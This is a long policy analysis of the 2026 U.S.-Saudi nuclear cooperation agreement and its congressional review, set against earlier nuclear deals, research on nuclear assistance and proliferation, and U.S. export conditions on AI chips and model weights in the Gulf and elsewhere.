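The Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) asks Congress to reject the deal or attach conditions to it. It argues that Washington would support enrichment in a country that has threatened to build weapons, under inspections weaker than the common standard. FDD, which is usually more hawkish, reaches the same conclusion and wants the President to renegotiate the deal to include the Additional Protocol and a ban on conversion, enrichment and reprocessing.

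Critics worry more broadly about precedent. Einhorn had asked how Washington could say no to South Korea after saying yes to Saudi Arabia, and the Trump administration has since said yes to both. The UAE may use its equal-terms clause to ask for better terms. FDD complains that the State Department's assessment does not examine whether Turkey, Egypt or the UAE would want enrichment too.

Iran is the most immediate problem. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, partly over its nuclear programme, and Washington has sought a suspension of Iranian enrichment for 15 to 20 years. Iran has long objected to limits that do not apply to others. It can now point to a rival that might get American centrifuges after a two-year study, without having to accept the inspections that Washington wants in Iran. There are grounds for treating the two countries differently, since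 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement and Saudi Arabia has no record of violations. But this is a better reason for stricter terms for Iran than for looser terms for Saudi Arabia.

Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, calls the deal "a starting gun for a nuclear arms race" and argues that a country with so much oil, gas, wind and sun does not need reactors. The second claim is weak, since the UAE is also rich in oil and relies on its Barakah nuclear plant. Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, makes a stronger argument. He wants the limits on enrichment and reprocessing, and rigorous inspections, so that a civil programme cannot hide a military one.

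### Trump's posts and the signed text

On 23 July, the day after the announcement, Trump wrote on social media that the deal did not allow enrichment and was "totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements under which the UAE, Bahrain and Morocco recognised Israel.

The first claim is true only in the narrow sense that nobody may enrich uranium under the agreement on the day it takes effect. But the two governments have agreed on a study, a 5% enrichment limit, a procedure for raising it to 20%, and extra inspections for an enrichment plant.

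The second claim has no basis in the agreement, which does not mention the Accords and which Trump had approved a week earlier without that condition. According to JINSA, the Saudis have indicated that they signed before he added it. They had not publicly responded to the condition by September, and Riyadh has long insisted that it will recognise Israel only once there is an irreversible path to a Palestinian state, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu rejects. The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns* reports that Trump still insisted on the condition in December.

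The President sent the agreement to Congress anyway. Gardner (2026), in *Trump sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress*, reported the submission and the demand on the same day. The President can still use the demand as leverage, because the end of congressional review allows the agreement to enter into force but does not compel him to complete the last steps. Once the agreement is in force, he could enforce the demand only by withholding export licences or cooperation for a reason that the agreement does not contain, and Saudi Arabia could fairly accuse him of changing the terms after signing.

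### The vote in Congress

Trump submitted the agreement a month after it was signed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculated that it could have taken effect as early as the end of October if he had submitted it immediately. Instead, the 90-day count was due to end on 14 December, about three weeks before the end of the 119th Congress. A slightly longer delay would have restarted the count in the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

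In October Markey and Merkley introduced a joint resolution of disapproval, and Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported that the Senate could vote after 29 November. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported that congressional aides from both parties expected a close Senate vote but doubted that there were enough votes to override a veto.

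Some Republicans were undecided. John Kennedy of Louisiana saw no sense in fighting one Middle Eastern country over nuclear weapons while encouraging another, and called the idea that the Saudis would use the technology peacefully "an adorable thought". Wright phoned senators, including Chris Coons, the Delaware Democrat due to take over the Foreign Relations Committee in January. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, whose inspectors would have to carry out the safeguards agreement, briefed Democratic senators in a private call on 2 December.

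In November 2025, James Risch of Idaho, the committee's Republican chairman, and Jeanne Shaheen, its senior Democrat, both said that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. A year later, Risch was telling wavering colleagues that the safeguards were sufficient, although the agreement contained neither the renunciation nor the protocol. John Cornyn of Texas also defended the agreement. In WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, he rejects any comparison with Iran and says that IAEA monitoring would reveal "anything different going on". He is probably right about the covered sites, but the monitoring would be least likely to find a secret plant elsewhere.

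As of 3 December 2026 the Senate had not voted. According to reports that day, a vote could come within hours or not until the following week. The agreement was therefore still on course to take effect after 14 December. Markey and Merkley said they would keep trying to stop it or add restrictions once Democrats controlled Congress. They could try to put conditions on export licences, as Congress did with China in 1985, but Trump could veto that as well.

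Even after entry into force, no nuclear cooperation could begin until the IAEA's Board approved the bilateral safeguards agreement. If the enrichment study started in December 2026 and kept to its timetable, it would end in December 2028, a few weeks before Trump leaves office, and the decision on a Saudi enrichment plant would fall to him or his successor.

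## Comparing the cases: when preconditions hold and when they give way

Suppliers have made similar demands of very different governments over the past two decades, and few of those governments accepted them in full.

| Case | What suppliers demanded | What the state accepted | Who checks, and where | What the state gained | Has it lasted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2008 | Safeguards on all its nuclear material | Safeguards on the plants it lists as civil, and a reduced protocol | IAEA, at the listed plants | Nuclear trade with NSG members | India has kept its pledges, but the NSG waived its own rule |
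| UAE, 2009 | An Additional Protocol, and no enrichment or reprocessing | Both, as binding obligations | IAEA, nationwide; the United States enforces the ban | American technology and fuel for Barakah | Yes |
| Argentina and Brazil, 2011 | An Additional Protocol before enrichment imports | Nothing new | ABACC and the IAEA, at declared plants | Eligibility to import enrichment technology | The "pending" arrangement is 15 years old |
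| Taiwan, 2013 | No enrichment or reprocessing | A binding ban | IAEA and the United States | Continued American supply | Yes, but its last power reactor closed in 2025 |
| Vietnam, 2014 | No enrichment or reprocessing | A non-binding statement of intent | IAEA; nobody enforces the statement | An American agreement | Yes |
| Jordan, talks until 2013 | No enrichment or reprocessing | Refused, but already had a protocol | IAEA, nationwide | No American agreement | It has neither an enrichment plant nor a power reactor |
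| South Korea, 2015 | American consent to enrich or reprocess covered material | Accepted | IAEA, and a joint commission with Washington | Continued supply, and some advance consent | For ten years, until Washington backed Korean enrichment |
| Iran, 2003 and 2016 | An Additional Protocol | Applied it provisionally, never ratified it | IAEA, nationwide while it applied | Relief from sanctions in 2016 | No, Iran stopped in 2006 and 2021 |
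| Saudi Arabia, 2026 | An Additional Protocol, and no enrichment or reprocessing | Neither; a bilateral safeguards agreement instead | IAEA, at covered sites | American reactors and a joint enrichment study | Not yet in force in early December 2026 |

### Whether the state already wanted the technology

The UAE and Taiwan signed binding renunciations, and neither was trying to acquire an enrichment plant at the time. The UAE had announced the policy thirteen months before it signed, and Taiwan had been under an American ban for decades. South Korea and Saudi Arabia wanted to enrich, Jordan wanted to keep the option, and none of the three signed a renunciation.

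Suppliers have sometimes stopped a government that did want the technology, but they did it by blocking a particular sale. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counts five countries whose plans to import enrichment or reprocessing plants the United States opposed in the 1970s: Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. In every case Washington prevented the export, wholly or in part, or obtained stronger safeguards. Pakistan still went on to enrich uranium with stolen designs, and Brazil developed its own centrifuges.

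A government's reasons for wanting the technology also affect what a supplier can usefully offer in exchange. McGoldrick lists several. Japan, Germany and Brazil, among others, doubted that foreign suppliers would always deliver fuel. Argentina, India and Iran wanted the prestige of an advanced industry. India's nuclear establishment also pressed for the technology, and some countries hoped to sell enrichment abroad. A guaranteed fuel supply addresses only the worry about being cut off. It suited the UAE, which wanted electricity, but it offers little to Saudi Arabia, whose energy minister has spoken of exporting fuel.

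### How much the buyer could lose

Power reactors make their owners dependent on a few foreign companies. When Miller wrote, 31 countries were running power reactors, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type. Eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, as did all five countries whose companies were building most of the world's reactors. A state that loses the goodwill of these suppliers may lose the electricity its reactors provide.

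That threat works best against existing customers. In 1976 South Korea had a reactor project that depended on American financing, and Taiwan's whole nuclear industry used American designs. Saudi Arabia, by contrast, has no reactors to lose, and it had bidders from four countries. Suppliers therefore have the least leverage before the first reactor is built, which is when they set their preconditions. The UAE accepted strict terms at that stage, but it had largely written them itself. Suppliers can also come to depend on their customers, as Washington now depends on South Korea's reactor builders.

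### When the supplier wants the partner more than the rule

Suppliers made the largest concessions to states they wanted as partners for other reasons. The United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India because it wanted closer ties with a large democracy on China's border. China's disputed reactor sales to its ally Pakistan follow the same pattern. In *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, Ganapathy describes the Saudi agreement similarly, as a way to keep the kingdom tied strategically and commercially to Washington and out of China's reach. She compares it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civil nuclear technology partly to keep developing countries away from the Soviet Union.

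Statistical work on suppliers' motives supports this reading. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000. He found that strategic interests explained who helped whom, and found very little support for the idea that non-proliferation norms guided suppliers. Kroenig (2009), in *Exporting the Bomb*, reached a similar result for the most dangerous transfers, such as enrichment plants and weapon designs. Suppliers were more likely to make these transfers when they shared an enemy with the recipient, when they were weak relative to it, and when they were less exposed to pressure from a superpower. Commercial motives did not explain the pattern.

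This finding is awkward for preconditions because a state that shares an enemy with its supplier may have a reason to want a bomb. Suppliers are most tempted to relax their terms for the governments most worried about their neighbours, such as those of Saudi Arabia and South Korea.

In *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, Cleary (2012) reviewed earlier American efforts and judged that Washington had hardly been "steadfast". He still thought that holding to the gold standard could make the policy sounder. The United States has since signed agreements with several partners that did not accept the standard, so it has not tried what he proposed.

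### How a concession to one state reopens terms with others

South Korea compared its terms with Japan's, and Saudi Arabia compared its terms with Iran's. The UAE's equal-terms clause limited what the United States could offer Jordan. Pakistan asked for an agreement like India's, and the United States refused.

Only the UAE and Egypt have a written right to raise the matter with Washington if a neighbour gets better terms. For other governments, another state's better terms have no legal force and matter only if they want the same terms. Thailand, the Philippines and Singapore accepted ordinary American terms, although Japan had long had better ones.

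The Saudi agreement could have wider effects because it changes American policy for a whole region. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* describes a shift from forbidding any new enrichment in the Middle East to taking part in partners' nuclear programmes and relying on close political and commercial ties to keep them peaceful. According to the article, other partners in the region are likely to seek similar agreements, and the approach could fail if a partner deceived Washington about its intentions, as Israel did in the 1960s, or became an enemy, as Iran did after 1979. Iran still operates the research reactor in Tehran that the United States supplied.

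Ganapathy does not expect the UAE to ask for new terms immediately, but she thinks that it and Turkey would react if Saudi Arabia began enriching uranium. If she is right, the agreement's effect on the neighbours depends mostly on the decision that follows the two-year study.

### What other suppliers ask of buyers

Opponents of strict conditions often argue that a refused buyer will go elsewhere, but whether that is true depends on what competing suppliers require. *Nuclear Export Controls* (Glasgow, Teplinsky and Markus, 2012) compares American rules with those of Russia, France, Japan and South Korea, as they stood in June 2011. The three lawyers wrote it for the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's lobby, which wanted lighter rules. Its comparison of the treaty texts is still the most useful part.

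| Supplier | Must the buyer ask before passing goods to another country? | Must it ask before reprocessing? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, in every agreement since 1978 |
| Japan | Usually | In most agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states, which also cover enrichment, but not with Kazakhstan |
| South Korea | Yes | In its agreement with the UAE, but not with Argentina |
| France | Yes, for plants, equipment and technology | Not in the agreements examined |
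| Russia | Only for plutonium, heavy water and uranium above 20%, in its agreement with Brazil | Not in the agreements examined |

All four competitors followed the NSG's guidelines, so they required IAEA safeguards, peaceful use and physical protection. If a buyer passed on ordinary goods, Russia asked only that the new recipient give the same assurances. Japan's consent rights came closest to the American ones but were narrower. They covered the nuclear material that Japan supplied and what the buyer made from it, but not plutonium made from other fuel in a Japanese-supplied reactor.

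Glasgow and colleagues did not study China. China's export regulations require a promise of peaceful use, IAEA safeguards and Chinese permission before resale, so its formal terms are close to the NSG's basic conditions. Its reactor sales to Pakistan show how far it will stretch them for an ally.

None of the four competitors legally required a cooperation agreement before exporting, although they had agreements with most of their main customers. They also licensed exports faster. South Korean officials normally had 15 days to decide on a licence, Russian officials up to 45 and Japanese officials 90. French decisions could take nine months, while a first American export of a reactor or its fuel usually took a year or more. Slow licensing does not in itself help non-proliferation, so the United States could remove much of this disadvantage by deciding faster, without giving up any condition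 on enrichment.

### Whether rivals would supply anyway

For reactors, the argument is largely right. The law firm Steptoe wrote in August 2026 that Egypt and Turkey had considered American partners but rejected a permanent ban on enrichment and turned to Russia. That explanation is doubtful, because neither Egypt's 1981 agreement with the United States nor Turkey's 2008 agreement contains such a ban. American companies could already have sold them reactors. Russia also agreed to lend Egypt $25 billion and is paying for most of the Turkish plant, which it will own. Either way, American refusal would not have kept reactors out of the two countries.

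The record for enrichment plants since the 1980s is different. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists every state that received help with enrichment, reprocessing or weapon design up to 2000. France, Italy and West Germany appear as suppliers in the 1970s. Their last entries are German help to Brazil from 1979, under a contract signed in 1975, and French help to Egypt in 1980. After that, the only suppliers of new recipients on the list are China and Pakistan, which were both outside the NSG at the time.

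Twice in the 1990s, a competing supplier was ready to sell nuclear technology to Iran but held back because the United States objected. In January 1995 Russia's atomic energy minister signed a protocol with Iran that included plans for a contract for a centrifuge plant. President Boris Yeltsin dropped the plan that May after President Clinton objected. In 1997 China cancelled the sale of a uranium conversion plant to Iran while it was trying to activate its own nuclear agreement with the United States. Iran later built the plant using Chinese designs, so the cancellation only delayed the project.

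There is no public evidence that Russia or China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Steptoe cites a Saudi commentator close to the royal court who warned that the kingdom could turn to China if Washington pushed too hard. That threat was credible only for the reactors, which a Chinese company had bid to build.

Russia profits from selling fuel for its reactors. Since 2007 it has also let other countries buy shares in an enrichment centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, without giving them access to the technology.

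Political scientists have debated how far competition weakens such restraint. Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), argues that buyers can play suppliers off against one another when there are many suppliers and no cartel controls their sales. She expects the great powers' efforts to prevent this to succeed most often when one of them dominates and least often when several compete. Her theory fits the French and West German offers of fuel-cycle plants in the 1970s. It would also predict more offers today, when the United States, China and Russia are rivals again, but neither Russia nor China has publicly offered such a plant to a newcomer.

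An American enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would weaken Washington's case against other countries selling such plants. Acting on the argument that rivals will supply them anyway could therefore make that argument true.

### What happens after states receive nuclear help

All these conditions assume that nuclear trade can help a state get weapons. Kroenig tested this for what he calls sensitive assistance, which means help designing or building a weapon, significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants. His data cover every state from 1945 to 2000. Twelve states received such assistance, and nine acquired nuclear weapons. Three of those nine (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received assistance.

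He used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor raises the chance of an event in any year for states that have not yet experienced it. After controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government, he found that sensitive assistance raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times the level for similar states without it. Among the 18 states that already had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%.

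These figures are very imprecise. His standard errors imply that the true multiple could plausibly lie anywhere between about 2 and 28 in the main model, and between about 1.1 and 17 for the states that already had programmes. The coding also matters when there are so few cases. His table lists Egypt as a recipient of French help in 1980, but his discussion cites it as a state that failed to get a bomb because it lacked substantial assistance.

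*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) makes a much broader claim. Using the same set of more than 2,000 agreements, Fuhrmann found that ordinary peaceful cooperation also made states more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially when they faced security threats. That cooperation included help that most suppliers regard as harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research and power reactors. He illustrated the mechanism with India and Pakistan. His article led to an exchange with four other scholars, including Kroenig, published as *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues 2010).

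Miller objected to what Fuhrmann had measured. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started to build a power reactor. Miller lists five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) as having sought nuclear weapons at some point. Power reactors cannot have led those five to seek weapons. A government's interest in nuclear technology may have led it both to sign agreements and to explore weapons.

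Miller therefore compared states with and without a power reactor in operation or under construction, from 1954 to 2000. The chance that a state would start a weapons programme in a given year was 0.51% with such a reactor and 0.20% without one. Counting only reactors in operation reversed the result, with a chance of 0.17% for states that had one and 0.25% for states that did not. These percentages imply only fifteen starts, four of them in states with a reactor running or under construction, including one where the reactor was already running.

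He then ran nine statistical models with three measures of energy programmes and different sets of controls. The estimated effect of energy programmes on the chance of seeking weapons was slightly negative in seven models, and it was not statistically significant at the 95% level in any of the nine. In the model with economic controls and the broadest measure, states with energy programmes had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, while industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among states that sought weapons, four of the nine with energy programmes got them, compared with three of the eight without.

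He gives two reasons why energy programmes might restrain states from seeking weapons. Foreign contracts and inspections make a parallel weapons programme easier to detect, and sanctions would do more harm to a state with reactors. He acknowledges that the tests have little statistical power, because both weapons programmes and energy programmes are rare. The tests could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

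The studies disagree less than their titles suggest because they measure different things. Kroenig covers enrichment, reprocessing and weapon designs but excludes power reactors, which are Miller's subject. Together, they support the usual advice to sell reactors but hold back fuel-cycle plants. An American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would probably count as sensitive assistance under Kroenig's definition, even as a black box.

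### What selection effects hide

These studies are observational, and suppliers and buyers choose their partners. Kroenig tried to correct for this by matching each aided state with the most similar unaided one, using wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and other measurable traits. With matching, the estimated increase in risk rose to more than 1,200%. But matching cannot account for a government's private intentions. Israel sought French help because it wanted the option of a bomb, so some of the apparent effect of the help may be due to that desire. The smaller estimate among states that already had weapons programmes is consistent with this, although the difference in samples could also explain it.

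Miller's reassuring result has the opposite problem. The energy programmes he studied operated under safeguards, export controls and American pressure, which he credits for much of the restraint. The fuel-cycle plants that Washington blocked in the 1970s never became part of those programmes. His findings are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if suppliers dropped the conditions.

Some determined states also avoid the open market, where the conditions apply. Israel, North Korea and Syria each tried to build a bomb without a public energy programme, and so did Iraq after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. Miller cites a 1983 CIA report that found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend on Iraq getting a large foreign reactor fairly soon. Iraq was working on enrichment by the end of the decade without such a reactor. So the good behaviour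 of reactor customers partly reflects which states become customers.

The same difficulty affects research on the Additional Protocol. Rebecca Davis Gibbons, in *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), attributes much of its spread to American effort, from routine diplomacy to inducements and pressure. States closely tied to the American-led order tended to adopt non-proliferation commitments early and with little persuasion, while others needed more persuading or held out. Egypt and Brazil fit this account fairly well. Saudi Arabia fits less easily, since it has depended on American protection for decades but refused the protocol until Washington stopped insisting on it. Countries close to the United States may have been willing to accept inspections without pressure, so their early adoption does not show how much the pressure added.

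The statistical studies of nuclear assistance end in 2000, when few states had a protocol in force and no partner had signed the UAE's terms, so they cannot test either condition. A good test would compare similar states that wanted enrichment, only some of which faced a demand to give it up. Only a handful of governments since 2009 would qualify, and Washington chose which of them to press.

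## Conditions already attached to exports of AI chips and models

American companies design most of the chips that train advanced AI models, so the US government can set terms for buyers of AI hardware much as it does for buyers of reactors. It does this mainly through export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods with both civil and military uses, can issue or withdraw a rule without waiting for Congress. Its July 2026 rule easing chip exports to the UAE took effect the day it became public, while a 123 agreement cannot take effect until it has been before Congress for 90 days.

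Most of BIS's conditions protect the exported goods. They limit who may own the chips or use their computing power, and some require data centres to guard them. A few restrict how the chips may be used, for instance in weapons work. No published American rule or agreement obliges a recipient state to limit its own AI development, for example by promising not to train models above a set size. Such a promise would be the nearest equivalent of the UAE's promise not to enrich uranium.

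### Vetting the data centre

An exporter normally needs a licence for each sale of controlled chips. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) allowed American companies to ship to a foreign data centre without individual licences after BIS had examined its operator once.

Operators had to show that their sites were secure against intruders and hackers, and to agree to visits by American officials. They might also have to name their customers. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". That assurance covered the American equipment but not the country's other AI work.

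According to BIS, a committee drawn from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments decided which operators to approve and could later remove them. Removal was a mild penalty by nuclear standards, since the operator would have to go back to individual licences but the scheme had no equivalent of the American right to take back reactors and fuel.

### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

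In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended this approach to most of the world. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the diffusion rule, divided countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies exempt from the limits and about 120 countries that faced caps. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips.

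BIS set the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

There were two ways to get chips beyond a country's cap. Companies from the United States and allied countries could apply for approval as validated end users, which let them build data centres in many countries under a single authorisation. Such a firm could place no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one capped country. Governments could double their national cap by signing an arrangement with Washington that brought their export controls, energy policy and technology security into line with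 American policy.

The rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) notes that this would have been the first export control on them.

That threshold applied to transfers of model weights, and the control did not stop a country from training a larger model for its own use. The chip caps would have slowed such a project, but a cap limits only what the supplier sells. It does not require the buyer to promise anything about chips it makes itself or gets from someone else. The nuclear equivalent would be the United States rationing centrifuges without asking anyone to give up enrichment.

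The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to apply, that it would not enforce the rule because it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The formal rescission came 18 months later, in a November 2026 rule. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), that rule also abolished the 2024 data-centre scheme and the control on model weights. BIS therefore no longer has an export control written specifically for weights.

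### Microsoft and G42

The best-known assurances in the Gulf are part of a business deal. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group whose Chinese ties had worried American officials. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies also signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

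Microsoft says its agreement with G42 covers security, export controls, checks on customers and the responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages for a breach through arbitration in London. The companies do not appear to have published the text.

Under the UAE's nuclear agreement, the US government can act if the UAE breaks its promises. The AI contract relies first on Microsoft for enforcement, but Microsoft owns part of the firm it would have to accuse and wants to sell cloud services in the UAE. Microsoft does have good reasons to keep its technology secure, and Washington could still refuse licences. However, a commercial contract doesn't give either government the standing that a treaty would.

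The assurances probably helped Microsoft get licences. In November 2025 the company reported that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, into the UAE under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration had since approved the equivalent of 60,400 more.

### The Gulf partnerships

In May 2025, days after withdrawing the diffusion rule, President Trump visited the Gulf and announced an AI partnership with the UAE. Its main project is a campus of data centres in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, nearly the output of the four reactors at Barakah. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres. The UAE committed to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

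This arrangement partly resembles a black-box enrichment plant, since the host gets the output while the supplier's staff control the equipment. But the UAE also wanted chips for its own companies, and has obtained them.

In November 2025, Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership and, during the same visit, declared their nuclear talks complete. The Commerce Department then approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 and the Saudi state-backed AI firm Humain. The approvals were conditional on both companies meeting strict security and reporting requirements, with BIS monitoring compliance. The department did not specify any limit on what either company could train.

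The UAE's terms became much easier in July 2026. The rule, published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), keeps a general licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts a list of approved recipients:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

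Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary consults the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, considers American interests and the applicant's compliance record, and decides within 30 days. State-owned corporations and government contractors do not qualify automatically, although BIS says it will look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

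The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply again. No supplier in the nuclear cases asked a customer to change its nationality. An American company would be easier for the US government to regulate, so the condition would tighten control over G42 without requiring any promise from the Emirati government.

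Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) stresses that access depends on approval of each entity. The list of approved entities is therefore the main safeguard. The rule sets no security standard for approved companies' data centres, whereas the licences of November 2025 came with security conditions. Any such conditions that still bind G42 must come from other agreements.

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to catch illegal resale. Its general bans on certain end uses and end users still apply, and it can amend the list after a breach. The rule gives the United States no right to recover chips already delivered.

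The same rule eases exports of some equipment for civil nuclear power, subject to conditions and record-keeping. The UAE's 2009 commitments, including the ban on enrichment, still apply to the nuclear goods, but no comparable commitments apply to the chips.

Trump also wants to sell AI systems more widely. In July 2025 he ordered the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications, with help from federal lenders. The packages must comply with export controls and rules on end users. The order's stated aim is to spread American technology and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Asking buyers to limit their own AI work would fit poorly with that aim.

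### Renting chips instead of importing them

A company can train a model on chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in another country, as many do. BIS had advised that this service fell outside its rules, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant departure from that advice.

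BIS had already been tightening controls on Chinese firms abroad. In May 2026 it confirmed that advanced chips need a licence if the recipient is headquartered in China, even when the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). This did not settle what computing power a Chinese company could rent from a foreign-owned data centre.

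BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers work done on these companies' behalf, which Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says includes training models for them or supplying models to them. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

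Twelve million TPP is the capacity of about 760 H100s. Running continuously at full rated speed, these chips would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold that the diffusion rule used for model weights. The limit is therefore far below what a company would need to train a leading model in a reasonable time. Operators can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work over several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share workloads as a single system.

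Suppliers and data centres do most of the checking. Under the rule, an exporter should keep records of how the data centre vets its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide enough information, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A data centre that later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence, even if it bought its chips years earlier.

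Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threat to cut off future supplies should matter because AI chips become outdated within a few years, while a reactor can run for decades. But it does not address models that a customer has already trained.

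The rule also puts pressure on governments. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if suppliers meet reporting requirements, which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as monthly. Singapore and Thailand had recently signed 123 agreements, so good standing on nuclear trade evidently does not carry over to chips. The Commerce Department also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules.

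The closest parallel in the nuclear cases is the supplier's right to refuse a resale to a third country. BIS has extended that idea from selling a machine to selling computing time on it. A government in Southeast Asia that trained a model for itself would not breach the remote-access limit, however much computing power it used.

Even China may buy some advanced chips, subject to conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed case-by-case licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200. Sellers must stay within a volume cap tied to American sales, and buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote use. The cap limits the supply of H200s, but Chinese buyers do not have to commit to any limit on the size of the models they train on them.

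### Checking where a chip is

Customer records can be false, and smugglers do not file them, so some members of Congress want chips to report their own location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, called for location checks on advanced chips within six months of becoming law, and for exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks.

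One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a challenge to the chip, which answers with a signature that only its built-in secret key can produce. If the reply arrives after a time t, the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light covers in that time:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels 300,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 2 milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. Signals travel more slowly in fibre-optic cable and equipment adds delays, so the actual distance is usually well below that limit. A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer without extracting the key or somehow leaving behind the part that replies.

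In August 2025, Nvidia objected to proposals to build "kill switches" or back doors into its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. A location check doesn't require either, since it can report a chip's position without giving anyone control of the chip. But Chinese regulators had already summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China, so even a limited check could reduce its sales. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had developed location software that customers could choose to use.

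A location check would help enforce a ban on resale, much as seals and cameras help inspectors follow nuclear material. It would not show who was renting the chip or what they were training on it, so it could not by itself verify a promise of restraint.

### The same two states under nuclear and AI terms

The UAE and Saudi Arabia allow a direct comparison, because each has negotiated with the United States over both technologies.

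| Subject | UAE, nuclear (2009) | Saudi Arabia, nuclear (2026, not in force by early December) | UAE, AI chips (2026) | Saudi Arabia, AI chips (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology the state gives up | Enrichment and reprocessing | None, but covered uranium needs American consent | None published | None published |
| Military use | Barred | Barred | Armed forces are approved recipients | No published general bar |
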